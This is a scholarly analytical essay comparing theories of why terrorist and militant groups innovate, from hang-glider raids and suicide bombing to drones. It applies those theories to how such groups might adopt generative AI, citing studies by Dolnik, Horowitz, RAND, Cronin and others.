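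The hang-glider raid of 1987 is the best evidence of rivalry. Abu Abbas, one of Jibril's lieutenants, had broken away a decade earlier to found a competing group. In 1980 and 1981 his men tried and failed three times to enter Israel by balloon or hang-glider. Jibril studied the failures and sent four men on motorised hang-gliders. Three never reached their target, but the fourth killed six soldiers before he died. Yasser Arafat, Jibril's bitter enemy, said that the raid had destroyed the myth of Israeli security.

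The idea spread through defection as well as rivalry. Abbas made the first attempt because experts who had been working on Jibril's plan for an airborne raid had defected to him, which fits the view that contacts decide who innovates. Jibril was also receiving money, weapons and training from Syria and the Soviet bloc, and his spectacular raids helped advertise him to sponsors, so prestige-seeking may have been partly a way to raise funds.

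Strategic frustration explains the attack less well. The PFLP-GC was about two years old when it attacked the airliners, so it had had little time to try a method and give up on it. But airports had tightened security after the PFLP's first hijacking, so the group was working around an obstacle. The attack also brought little prestige, and the group withdrew its claim of responsibility after a public outcry.

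### When attachment makes groups repeat themselves

In 1995 Basayev led a large force into southern Russia to bring the Chechen war to Russian soil. Russian forces stopped him on the way, so he improvised and took hostages in the town of Budyonnovsk. The raid made him a legend. After another commander copied it in Kizlyar, Basayev boasted that "Budyonnovsk and Kizlyar will repeat themselves until Russia recognizes the Chechen republic". He returned to mass hostage-taking at a Moscow theatre in 2002 and at a school in Beslan in 2004.

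Neither the Moscow theatre siege nor the Beslan school siege advanced Shamil Basayev's strategy. After the theatre siege, he kept the tactic and corrected the details instead of trying something else. Russian forces had ended that siege by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, so the attackers at Beslan came prepared for gas. This is a narrow form of problem-driven search, in which a group fixes its preferred method without asking whether the method works.

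Dolnik's best evidence of attachment is that Basayev's group sometimes made choices that hurt its chances. It sent two women to kill Akhmad Kadyrov, the leader of the pro-Russian Chechen administration, at a gathering where women could not enter the men's prayer area, and they failed. At the theatre, the attackers spent time in the lobby changing into uniforms, which could have ruined the operation. Neither choice is easy to explain by a practical motive. Basayev said he would not need suicide attacks if somebody gave him cruise missiles, but Dolnik doesn't believe him.

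17 November was just as attached to its equipment, and in its case the attachment discouraged change. The group killed 23 people in 27 years. It used one Colt .45 pistol in six killings and a second .45 in others, and it kept a stolen .38 for shooting anyone who interrupted an attack. It also used bombs, and it added rockets after unexpectedly obtaining some in a raid. But the Colt was its signature, probably because the press reported in 1976 that ballistic tests linked the group's first two murders to the same gun. From then on, using that gun served as a claim of responsibility.

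Prestige-seeking doesn't always lead to innovation. The Greek group 17 November became notorious by refusing to change. Whether a prestige-seeking group innovates depends on what it wants people to admire, and 17 November wanted to look like a mysterious avenger. It had no ambition to govern and no need to impress a mass following. It was also on friendly terms with ELA, the other main left-wing armed group in Greece, so it had no rival to outdo.

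For more than two decades the Greek police didn't arrest a single member of a domestic terrorist group. They increased their presence only after 17 November's attacks peaked in 1991. The group then declined and never recovered, but it still didn't innovate. Dolnik gives two explanations that don't fit together well. When he discusses police pressure, he suspects that the group lacked the ability to change, but at the end of the chapter he concludes that it had limited itself by choice. If it lacked the ability, attachment may not explain why it didn't innovate. The members included a beekeeper, a painter of religious icons, two electricians and several plumbers, all of them part-time terrorists with little military training. They weren't short of weapons. British investigators calculated that the group's armoury would have lasted another 275 years at its usual rate of attack.

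### Islamic State's drones

Hezbollah and Hamas had tried using drones against Israel, without much effect, before the Islamic State adapted ordinary commercial models in the later years of its self-declared caliphate. The Islamic State used them to film its battles, find enemy positions, direct attacks as they happened and drop small munitions. The drones also helped its propaganda, because they shot dramatic footage and because supporters celebrated the group for having them at all.

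ICSR describes the Islamic State's weapons as modest and fairly primitive, and says the group's real success was proving that such cheap machines could work in battle. Salafi-jihadist groups regard communication as an end in itself, so the Islamic State could value a weapon more for the films it produced than for the damage it did.

But the drones were also useful in battle, so it is hard to tell how much the Islamic State wanted them for prestige. A commander who cared nothing for prestige might still have wanted them for reconnaissance. ICSR seems to consider the question open, since it advises governments to assess how much jihadists want particular technologies for symbolic reasons.

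AI is less suited to this kind of display. Anyone can recognize a drone, but the better an AI-generated newsreader is, the fewer people notice that it isn't human. A group that wants credit for using AI has to tell its audience, some of whom may then trust its videos less. A group that hides its use of AI probably uses it for practical reasons.

### Does rivalry make groups innovate?

Phillips writes that Mia Bloom brought outbidding into terrorism studies in 2004 and 2005 to explain suicide bombing. Bloom argued that groups competing for public support adopt the tactic to stand out, and that their continued use of it depends on public acceptance.

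Palestinian groups provide the standard example. Suicide bombing helped make Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad popular, so the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, which had ties to Fatah, took it up in 2002, and smaller secular groups followed. The Brigades then began to send women as bombers, which attracted attention around the world. Hamas had refused female volunteers on religious grounds for almost ten years, but Dolnik reports that it then began accepting them. Each step counts as innovation, even though most of the groups were copying others.

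Most statistical tests compare countries. Researchers count the armed groups in each one and check whether places with more groups have more terrorism. The results conflict:

- Findley and Young, in *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?* (2012), found little general support for outbidding. Competition went with suicide bombing in some countries and not in others.
- Erica Chenoweth (2010) found that competition went with more terrorism and with the appearance of new groups.
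- Stephen Nemeth (2013) found that it went with more violence among nationalist and religious groups and less among left-wing ones.
- Justin Conrad and Kevin Greene (2015) found that it went with more shocking violence, such as attacks on civilians instead of government targets.
- Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, examined every country from 1970 to 2015 and found support for the basic claim that more groups mean more violence.

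Phillips, who reviewed the earlier studies, notes that the number of groups in an area is a crude measure of outbidding. Greece had three left-wing armed groups, which would count as competition, but 17 November and ELA got on well and may have cooperated. It is also uncertain whether having more groups causes more violence, because a weak state or a widespread grievance could produce both.

A bigger problem is that these studies mostly measure violence. A group can outbid its rivals by using the same methods more often, so a count of attacks can't show whether rivalry leads to investment in AI. Phillips does cite his own 2015 study as evidence that competition can encourage groups to innovate and help them last longer.

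Dolnik's cases and the experts at the 2010 workshop gave little support to the theory that rivalry drives innovation. Aum tried to murder two rival cult leaders, but their cults were peaceful, so Aum could stand out through violence alone. Riyadus-Salikhin recruited fighters from other Chechen units and had no serious competitor. Only the PFLP-GC fitted the theory. Dolnik concluded that competition leads to innovation only if at least one of the rivals already prizes novelty.

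He also expected rivalry to matter less in future, because religious groups with global aims would share a goal and have no reason to threaten one another. But al-Qaida and the Islamic State fell out. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Terrorists Marketplace*, each launched attacks that seemed designed to draw attention away from the other, first in Syria and Iraq and later in France, Mali, Nigeria and Somalia.

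### Whether attachment can predict anything

Expressive attachment to weapons did best in Dolnik's comparison, but all four groups had it, so it can't by itself distinguish the innovators from 17 November, which barely innovated. The groups differed in the kind of weapon they were attached to, since Aum loved futuristic weapons and 17 November loved an old pistol. Dolnik accepts this and says that the sophistication of the cherished weapon is the deciding factor. But that makes the claim nearly circular, because it comes close to saying that groups keen on new weapons acquire new weapons.

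Other explanations fit the four cases equally well. By Dolnik's own ratings, all three innovators had plentiful resources and were open to new ideas, and 17 November had neither. Four cases are too few to separate ten possible drivers. Dolnik plays down money by citing groups outside his sample. Shining Path, the Peruvian Maoist group, took in between $20 million and $100 million a year in the early 1990s and remained technologically conservative, while the IRA innovated on $6 million to $10 million.

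Dolnik doesn't test attachment as severely. Nearly all his outside examples support it, such as the nineteenth-century anarchists who sang in praise of dynamite. The IRA fits less well. He cites its nostalgia for the Thompson submachine gun, long after the gun was obsolete, as attachment, but elsewhere he treats the group as an innovator. If a group can be attached to an old gun and still innovate in other ways, attachment to a weapon is less useful to an analyst than he suggests.

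The argument can also be circular. An analyst learns that a group has bought drones, concludes that its leaders are fascinated by drones, and then explains the purchase by that fascination. Some of the evidence for attachment is of this kind. The main sign that 17 November was attached to its pistol is that it kept using it. Aum had a song praising sarin, the nerve gas it made, but the song may be a result of the sarin program and not a sign of what motivated it. Jibril's boyhood tinkering would be better evidence, except that Dolnik takes the story of the patents from a book published in 1990, when Jibril was already famous for his bombs. Books are rarely written about militant leaders who loved gadgets but never did anything with them, so such cases are likely to be missing from the evidence.

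Evidence from before the innovation would avoid this. Dolnik suggests looking for it in leaders' speeches and writings, including scorn for rivals' operations and boasts about technical skill. Osama bin Laden liked to have his Kalashnikov visible in interviews, while Shining Path's portraits of its leader, Abimael Guzmán, showed him with a book. Private instructions would be better evidence than speeches, because a leader has less reason to show off in them. Impractical choices, like the uniforms in the theatre lobby, are good evidence too, but an analyst sees them only once the operation is under way, so they can help to explain an innovation but rarely to predict one.

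As with frustration, a fair test would have to include groups that never innovated. Readers who didn't know which groups later innovated could score each leader's earlier statements for interest in technology. Researchers could then check whether groups with high-scoring leaders innovated more over the following five years than other groups with similar money and skills.

Even statements with known dates need care, because leaders bluff. After the hang-glider raid, Jibril told a Lebanese newspaper that Libya was training his men to fly heavier aircraft on suicide missions, but no such attack appears in Dolnik's history of the group. In 2006 Dolnik forecast that Riyadus-Salikhin would be drawn to chemical weapons, because it accused Russia of using them. Basayev died that July, so the forecast was never tested much.

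What groups say about AI will be especially hard to interpret. Jibril's passion for gadgets was unusual among militants in 1968, but in 2026 almost every organisation says it is excited about AI. The Islamic State's Afghan branch soon withdrew its claim that AI was a religious duty, so such declarations may commit a group to very little. A better sign would be a leader privately seeking money and people for AI before any rival had them.

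## The view that resources and contacts decide who innovates

Frustration and prestige-seeking both explain why groups want new methods. The third view holds that nearly every armed group wants better methods, but only those with enough adoption capacity and the right contacts get them. These contacts may be an ally who already uses the method, a sponsor who pays, or a host who gives the group somewhere safe to practise. A leader who wants money and staff for AI may therefore be unable to get them.

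### Which groups adopted suicide bombing

Horowitz's 2010 study of how suicide bombing spread is the most thorough test of this view. He judged a new method by how much money it needs and how much organisational change it requires, meaning how far a group has to alter its recruitment, training and command. Suicide bombing needs little money (by one often-quoted estimate, $150 a bomb) but a great deal of organisational change. A group has to find people willing to kill themselves, prepare them differently from fighters who are supposed to escape, and accept the loss of whoever it sends. Commanders whose standing depends on older kinds of operation have reasons to object.

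Horowitz predicted that young groups would adopt an innovation more often than old groups, because they have fewer habits and fewer people who can block a change. He also expected groups in contact with an adopter to adopt it too, because much of what they needed to know was hard to learn from a distance.

He started with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and July 2006. Some of them barely existed, so he kept only the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of adoption while holding the others constant:

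log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × religious + b₃ × link to al-Qaida + …

Here p is the probability that a group has adopted, and each b is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the data. Raising e to the power of b gives the multiplier on the odds. These are the multipliers from the version with ten characteristics:

| Characteristic | Multiplier on the odds of adopting |
|---|---|
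| Each extra year since the group's founding | 0.95 |
| Religious motivation | 6.6 |
| Strong link to al-Qaida | 6.5 |
| Based in Lebanon | 4.8 |
| Based in Israel, the West Bank or Gaza | 7.0 |
| Nationalist or separatist motivation | No clear effect |

The estimates are rough because there were so few adopters. The true multiplier for a link to al-Qaida could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 29.

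When Horowitz let the effect of age differ between religious and other groups, he found it almost entirely among the religious ones. A religious group in its first five years had an estimated 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting, which fell to 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For other groups the chance never rose much above 8 percent, and age made no clear difference. He suggests that religious networks passed the know-how from group to group (69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic). If so, being young and flexible mainly helped groups that had others to learn from.

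Age is the weakest part of the study. Horowitz counted it from a group's founding to 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so the variable is really a founding date. A group that formed in 1970 and collapsed in 1975 counts as 36 years old. Groups founded after 2001 may have adopted suicide bombing because they were young or because it had become common by then, and about two-thirds of the adoptions he lists date from 2002 or later. He replied to this objection that adopters tended to be young when they adopted, even in the early years, but adopters' ages can't show whether the non-adopters were any older.

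### Why the non-adopters matter

The political scientist Robert Pape studied only groups that used suicide bombing and concluded that foreign occupation drove them to it. Horowitz accepts that many of these groups felt occupied, but so did many that never adopted the tactic, including the IRA and ETA. Across all 233 groups, nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt it. Nationalism is only a proxy for occupation, but the comparison shows that a cause that seems obvious among innovators can look weaker once other groups are included. The same could happen to frustration, because the case studies supporting it covered only groups that had innovated.

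Horowitz didn't measure frustration, though. He assumed that groups under constant threat of destruction all have an interest in tactics that might work, and then asked which of them could change. His regressions can show that contacts matter, but they can't rule out that failure matters too.

Some of Horowitz's examples count against the frustration view. Hezbollah ran its suicide campaigns at times of relative strength, and al-Qaida took up the tactic before the United States invaded Afghanistan. The IRA fought a long and frustrating war and never adopted suicide attacks. Horowitz argues that this was because the IRA judged its operations partly by whether its own members survived, and because it had built a command structure resembling a regular army's. Other scholars think it feared losing public support, which would make its choice a matter of motive rather than capacity.

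The histories also include groups that turned to their contacts for expertise. When al-Qaida began planning its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa, it already had money, weapons and committed members. Osama bin Laden still sent some of his senior people to learn from Hezbollah, despite the two groups' religious differences. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them from Hamas, and Hamas members there apparently trained with Hezbollah. Nearly every group that adopted suicide bombing up to 2006 had some connection to an earlier adopter. The causation could run the other way, since a group that has decided to adopt will look for a teacher. Horowitz concedes this but argues that a group wouldn't need a teacher if the knowledge were easy to get.

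### Which groups pursued unconventional weapons

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are much harder to acquire than a suicide bomber's explosives, so capacity ought to matter more. *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) used public data to identify which kinds of groups tried to obtain these weapons. Groups with alliances were more likely to try, and so were groups based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong connections to the wider world. The study found no significant link with religious ideology, although earlier case studies had suggested one. This fits Horowitz's interpretation of his own result, that religion mattered because it connected groups to each other.

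Alliances therefore matter in both studies, but it is less clear why. An ally might supply expertise or ambition. Groups may also attract allies because they are already large and capable, in which case an alliance reflects their capacity without adding to it.

*Breaking taboos*, a later study of 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012, looked at how groups behaved as well as how they were organised. Few pursued unconventional weapons, but those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to. Such attacks seem to reflect a willingness to break norms more than money or skill. So motive seems to explain part of why some groups pursue these weapons and others don't, even though the weapons demand a lot of money and skill.

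### Written and hands-on knowledge

In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), Brian Jackson and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, offered a reason why contacts matter so much. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down or build into equipment, from tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement people gain through practice. One group can quickly give another a manual, but learning a hands-on skill usually requires a teacher who is physically present or a long period of trial and error.

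The IRA reportedly took its first mortar designs from military reference books, but the early weapons went off course and killed civilians and the people firing them. Its engineers corrected the faults over many versions. Groups that learn this way risk accidents and failed attacks. Gary Ackerman's paper for Rasmussen and Hafez cites data suggesting that about 47 percent of the IRA members who died in Northern Ireland between 1970 and 1998 died in accidents with guns or explosives. Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian jihadist group, planted 38 bombs on Christmas Eve 2000, and almost half failed to go off.

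Jackson's team broke learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the people who need it, and storing it so that the group doesn't lose it when someone dies or goes to prison. A group can fail at any of them. A cell might obtain a good manual that nobody understands, or have one expert whose arrest ends the whole project. The team listed eight characteristics that affect how well a group learns:

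- its structure and chain of command
- its means of communication
- its culture
- the resources it spends on learning
- its connections to sources of knowledge
- the conditions it operates in
- the stability of its membership
- its ability to absorb new knowledge, which depends partly on what members already know

A sponsor can help with several of these at once. When Hezbollah's detonators stopped working reliably, its sponsors sent better ones. The IRA had no such supplier and had to adapt its own. In RAND's terms, sponsorship frees part of a group's "learning budget" for other things. A group without a sponsor may become less dangerous when it pursues an ambitious project, because it could have used the same people and money for attacks it already knew how to carry out.

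RAND's evidence has the selection problem that Horowitz tried to avoid. The team chose five groups with a reputation for innovation and only briefly mentioned poor learners, such as Black Star, a Greek group that stuck to setting cars on fire and using gas-canister bombs. The study helps explain how groups learn, but it can't show how well any of the eight characteristics predicts which groups will learn.

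### Large groups or small ones

Scholars disagree about who is best placed to innovate. Tucker favours small, new and entrepreneurial groups, while Jackson favours large and rich ones.

The experts at the 2010 workshop were closer to Jackson, and agreed that larger or wealthier groups would find innovation easier. A large group can pay for experiments that fail and give specialists time to improve. Research on other kinds of organisation has also found that larger ones generally adopt new methods sooner. But the experts did not think every kind of outside help mattered, and had doubts about state sponsors and safe havens. Jackson is also less one-sided than the dispute suggests, and warns that extra members need extra management.

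Horowitz's results fit Tucker's view better. Fatah adopted suicide bombing later than Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which were both much younger, and did so only through the newly created al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades. ETA killed Spain's prime minister in 1973, before it had a full hierarchy or a steady income from kidnapping and extortion, although the operation involved about 30 members. Moghadam warns that analysts who watch only established groups can miss independent entrepreneurs on the margins of those groups, as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed once was.

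There are good reasons to expect old and successful groups to fall behind in innovation. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) draws on business research to argue that success makes organisations complacent and that growth adds departments that must all agree to a change. It also cites Ackerman's "guardians of the status quo", the members who would lose influence if the group changed.

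The two positions conflict less if they concern different kinds of innovation. Horowitz borrows the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea that established firms are good at improving what they already do, but bad at changes that make their experience worthless. A large armed group would then be better at refining its bombs, and a new group better at a method that requires a different kind of organisation.

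Size may also help a group at one stage of innovation and hurt it at another. Ackerman reports that Everett Rogers, a leading scholar of how innovations spread, reviewed several hundred studies and found that no single structural feature strongly predicted how innovative an organisation was. Rogers thought that features that help an organisation adopt an idea might hinder it in carrying the idea out, or the reverse. The 11 September attacks fit this fairly well, because an outsider brought the plan and al-Qaida supplied the money and the men. If this is the usual pattern, analysts should pay most attention to outside entrepreneurs who have access to the leaders of rich organisations.

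### The adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors describe four phases that groups often pass through when they take up a new technology:

1. Early adoption. The group tries the technology and mostly fails.
2. Iteration. Companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group benefits from the improvements while it learns.
3. Breakthrough. The group's success rate rises sharply.
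4. Competition. Governments and companies develop countermeasures, and each side tries to stay ahead of the other.

The best example in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) is the Islamic State's use of social media to direct attacks abroad. Before the group's rise, the al-Qaida preacher Anwar al-Awlaki used YouTube to inspire attacks but rarely coordinated them. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for the Islamic State, recruited attackers online much faster, but the police arrested nearly all of his recruits. His successors moved their conversations to encrypted apps, and one of these successors, according to the paper, was in contact with the team whose bombings killed more than 30 people in Brussels in March 2016. Social media companies then became much better at removing the group's accounts.

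Their account of drones fits a single group's learning less well. The early failure was Aum Shinrikyo's remote-controlled helicopter, which crashed in 1994. The example of iteration is Rezwan Ferdaus, an American arrested in 2011 over a plot to fly model aircraft into government buildings. The breakthrough is the Islamic State's, from 2014 onwards. These three actors were unconnected, and the main improvement between them was in the equipment on sale. The curve therefore partly reflects the development of a consumer product, which is closer to the fourth view, that the technology matters more than the group.

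The researchers say that the curve is a common pattern, not a law. Some groups succeed at the first attempt and disappoint later. Others never get past the early failures, but both of the detailed case studies end in success, so they can't show how often groups give up. Without that figure, a group that fails at its first attempt could be about to succeed or about to give up. Adoption capacity would help to distinguish these cases, because a group needs enough money, people and patience to survive its failures until the technology improves.

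### When failure removes the means

Failure can make a group want a new method while taking away what it needs to adopt one, which is a problem for the frustration view. In a simple model, the chance of innovation equals motive multiplied by means, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A comfortable group might have a motive of 0.2 and means of 0.8, which gives 0.16. Setbacks might raise its motive to 0.5 and reduce its means to 0.5, which gives 0.25. If the group is then nearly destroyed, its motive might rise to 0.8 and its means fall to 0.2, which brings the chance back to 0.16.

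This is the same hump that March and Shapira's work on attention suggests, but its cause is different and easier for outsiders to check. They can often estimate how many members a group has lost, whether it is still paying salaries and how much territory it holds.

The kind of failure matters too. The groups most likely to innovate may be those whose setbacks block their goals but leave their resources intact. This was true of the two clearest cases of strategic frustration, the PFLP and Aum Shinrikyo. The PFLP could still raise a special unit, and Aum was soon richer than ever. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs, by contrast, got worse as its engineers died.

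If a patron keeps a group's means at 0.5 while its motive rises to 0.8, the group's chance of innovating should rise to 0.4 instead of falling. Al-Qaida's Yemen branch, which got drones from the Houthis, fits this prediction, but it is only one case. A better test would compare collapsing groups with and without patrons.

Multiplying motive by means also assumes they are separate, but often they aren't. Dolnik stressed at the 2010 workshop that a group may innovate because somebody with an unusual skill happens to join. Ackerman agreed, adding that a scientist could become a terrorist, though terrorists are unlikely to become scientists. In such cases the group has the means before it knows what it wants to do with them.

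### What AI does to adoption capacity

A chatbot gives people without specialist training access to some of what a specialist knows, so it may weaken the link between capacity and innovation. Horowitz's two demands help to show where:

| Use of AI | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Groups with enough capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | None | Almost none | Almost all |
| Paid accounts, trainers and an AI unit | Some | Some, including new staff and security rules | Groups with a steady income and trusted specialists |
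| Purpose-built tools | More, though free software lowers the cost | A great deal | Groups that can recruit or hire engineers |

Capacity should therefore separate groups only from the second row down, where investment in AI begins.

Some researchers expect the barriers to fall for harder methods as well. Harmouch (2026), writing about al-Qaida in the *Washington Quarterly*, argues that the technical barriers that once kept unconventional weapons in the hands of states are eroding. In a 2019 master's thesis, *Predicting Artificial Intelligence's Effect on Non-State Armed Groups' Organizational Structures*, Alyammahi began with the hypothesis that AI's effect on an armed group would depend on the group's capacity to adopt new technology, but largely rejected it.

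The thesis is a forecast from before public chatbots, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since. Alyammahi's predictions are also in tension, because AI would let groups manage with fewer people but require them to recruit more skilled ones. A group that needs more skilled recruits still depends on its capacity, because some groups are much better than others at attracting them.

RAND's distinction suggests that a chatbot helps most with written knowledge, which it supplies very well. It can also do part of a teacher's job by answering follow-up questions and adapting explanations to the user. It can't give someone hands-on skill or vouch for a stranger. A user who knows nothing about a subject may also miss a wrong answer, since absorbing new knowledge depends on prior knowledge. When the task is digital, such as translating a speech or writing code, the AI can often do the work,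 and the user needs much less skill. Capacity should therefore lose importance fastest in propaganda, fraud and hacking, and more slowly in anything that involves physical equipment.

Boko Haram's AI units, as Antonia Juelich's interviewees described them, are close to what RAND describes. Armed groups have long put people with scarce skills into separate units, and the factions apparently did the same with AI, even though it was supposed to make specialists less necessary. This may be temporary, because chatbots have become easier to use since the period the interviewees described.

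Contacts could lose importance too, because a group that wants to learn about AI can ask a chatbot, whereas al-Qaida had to send people to Hezbollah to learn about suicide bombing. If chatbots replace human teachers, isolated groups should set up AI units about as often as well-connected groups with similar incomes. If they don't, AI units should spread between allied groups, as suicide bombing did, with the first adopters training the others.

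## The view that the technology matters more than the group

The fourth view explains adoption by the properties of the technology rather than by a group's frustration, prestige-seeking or capacity to adopt. On this view, armed groups and criminals take up whatever is cheap, simple, reliable and already common, and these properties predict adoption better than any leader's state of mind. If so, an analyst who wants to know who will use AI should start with which tools are on sale and what they cost.

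### Dynamite, the AK-47 and Cronin's list

The fullest version of this view comes from the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, in *Power to the People* (2019). She argues that the biggest surprises in warfare came when a technical advance coincided with a change in who could use it. Her main historical example is dynamite, which factories all over the world made because it was useful to industry. According to a review of the book in War on the Rocks, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives plant. Later, the AK-47 rifle, which was light, simple and very reliable, allowed small bands of insurgents to match government troops at close range.

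The dynamite figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England and Wales. Explosives factories also tended to serve industrial regions, which had more people, labour disputes and radicals. To show that supply drove the bombings, one would need to know how many would have happened inside those circles anyway.

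Cronin lists ten properties that suit a technology to violent groups: it is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. A review published by APS, the American Physical Society, quotes further traits from the book. The technology usually works in combination with other new tools, people find unexpected uses for it, and it is "symbolically resonant". This last trait makes prestige relevant again, because how much a weapon impresses people depends on the audience and on what the group wants them to think.

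### Clarke and Newman's list

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman had reached a similar position from the study of burglary and car theft. In *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007), they argue that crime and terrorism are not fundamentally different. Situational crime prevention tries to reduce opportunities for crime and makes little attempt to change criminals' character. Applied to terrorism, it treats attackers as rational people who choose among the opportunities they have. Clarke and Newman therefore recommend that governments study each type of attack separately and control the tools it needs.

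They list nine qualities that make a weapon attractive, with initials that spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe.

Hijacking is a good case for the argument of *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), which has a chapter on it. Airport screening cut American hijackings sharply, although nothing suggests that would-be hijackers had become any less frustrated. The lost opportunity explains why hijackings fell, but we also need a motive to explain why some groups seem to have turned to kidnapping and assassination instead.

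### Capability, availability and effect

In the May 2026 issue of *CTC Sentinel*, a journal from the US military academy at West Point, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University merged the two lists and applied the result to generative AI. They start from the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is what something offers its user. A tree offers food to one animal and an escape route to another. Tools can also offer things their designers never intended, as when the IRA found a use for a gadget sold to remind drivers about parking meters. And a tool can seem to offer something it doesn't, as when a chatbot gives a confident wrong answer to someone who can't tell it is wrong.

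The three researchers sort all 19 properties into three categories.

| Category | From Clarke and Newman | From Cronin | Verdict on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the tool can do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, mature, customisable, concealable | Faster and cheaper propaganda and research; little that is new |
| Availability: how easily a group can use it | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available | Very high wherever there is internet access |
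| Effect: what using it achieves | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective | Limited so far |

The researchers think generative AI mostly speeds up what terrorists could already do. For example, groups have been able to research targets online for years, and AI helps them get through the material faster. The researchers found many imagined scenarios for new kinds of attack but little evidence. They point out that al-Qaida put significant resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without ever showing a serious operational capability.

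They doubt that more propaganda means more recruits, because everybody else can produce more content too, so extremists have to compete harder for the same attention. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, since it rests on general theories of communication and on the limited uses that researchers had seen by then.

They conclude that generative AI can make terrorism more efficient, but that there is limited evidence it fundamentally changes what terrorists can do. They also distinguish between communication and attacks. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to television to social media, but they still tend to attack with what is at hand, such as knives and vehicles. AI should therefore spread through their media work well before their operations. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism*, a systematic review of 28 sources,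 starts from nearly the opposite premise, that terrorist organisations have been willing to innovate instead of relying on tested tactics. Some of this disagreement may come from treating a new way to publish and a new way to attack as the same sort of innovation.

Glazzard and his colleagues warn that nobody has empirically validated either Cronin's list or Clarke and Newman's, and they think several items are open to challenge. Both lists would be hard to validate. "Effective" is close to circular, because the evidence that a weapon is effective is often that groups keep using it. Neither list weights its properties, so a tool with seven of the ten fits the theory whether or not it spreads, because the missing three can explain a failure to spread. The examples are also mostly weapons that did spread, and a test would need some cheap, simple, concealable tools that terrorists ignored.

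The view also has a limit that no amount of testing could remove. A tool's properties are nearly the same for every group, so they can explain when and how widely it spreads, but not why one group adopts it and its neighbour doesn't. Suicide bombs are cheap, for example, yet most of the groups in Horowitz's study never used one. This limit matters less for a free chatbot, since the view implies that more or less every group will use it.

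### Few lead and most follow

A related argument comes from the study of how innovations spread. In an article published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, writers from the American counterterrorism centre NCITE apply it to terrorists. They say that late adopters make up about 85 percent of the mainstream market, and that most violent groups likewise wait until a technology is affordable, available, proven and easy to use.

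The 85 percent figure mostly reflects how the theory defines its categories. Everett Rogers, who popularised the theory, drew a bell curve of when people adopt something and divided it at fixed distances from the average. Everyone who adopts later than one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) before the average counts as part of the majority or as a laggard, and on a bell curve that is always about 84 percent. The share would be the same for any technology, so it can't show that terrorists are unusually slow, and it doesn't identify the groups in the other 16 percent.

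CSIS reaches a similar view without relying on the curve. Its July 2026 brief calls terrorists "capable adopters", who usually take up technology that is already on sale, widespread, or proven by governments and industry. The 11 September attacks combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. For AI, Byman and Subrahmanian expect groups to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source models, and expect the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Such models are plentiful. On 26 May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models, although many models on such sites are variants of one another.

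Drones show that armed groups don't all invest in a technology just because it is cheap and common. According to CREST, a 2023 study by Håvard Haugstvedt identified 18 militant groups or other actors around the world with links to more than five drone attacks each between 2013 and 2023. That is a lot of diffusion for one decade, but there are hundreds of armed groups, and for most of that time anyone could buy a drone in a shop. Some groups will have tried drones but fallen below the study's cut-off, which roughly separates innovation from investment. The technology view therefore seems better at explaining which groups try a technology than which groups invest in it.

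CREST also describes a clear exception. In 1984 Louis Beam, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan in Texas, set up a computer bulletin board for white supremacists, at a time when fewer than one in ten Americans owned a computer. His fellow extremists were sceptical, so he toured the country with his Commodore 64 to persuade them. Computers were also not especially easy to use, so a theory based on the tool's properties would have predicted that his movement would wait. Beam looks more like Dolnik's leaders with an attachment to new technology, although he also had a practical reason, which was to make the movement harder for the government to infiltrate.

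### What frustration could still predict

A group needs little reason to try a tool that costs almost nothing. Suppose every group has an appetite for new methods, measured from 0 to 1, and takes up a tool when its appetite exceeds the tool's cost on the same scale. Suppose also that the frustration view is right, so that thriving groups have appetites spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and failing groups from 0.25 to 0.75. These figures and the costs below are invented.

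| Use of AI | Cost | Thriving groups that adopt | Failing groups that adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 0.05 | 90% | 100% |
| AI unit with paid accounts | 0.4 | 20% | 70% |
| Purpose-built tools | 0.6 | 0% | 30% |

Failing groups are more eager for change in every row, but they adopt the chatbot at nearly the same rate as other groups. A clear difference in adoption appears only when the tool costs enough to deter some groups. An analyst who counted chatbot users would conclude that frustration was irrelevant, which would be wrong for the AI units.

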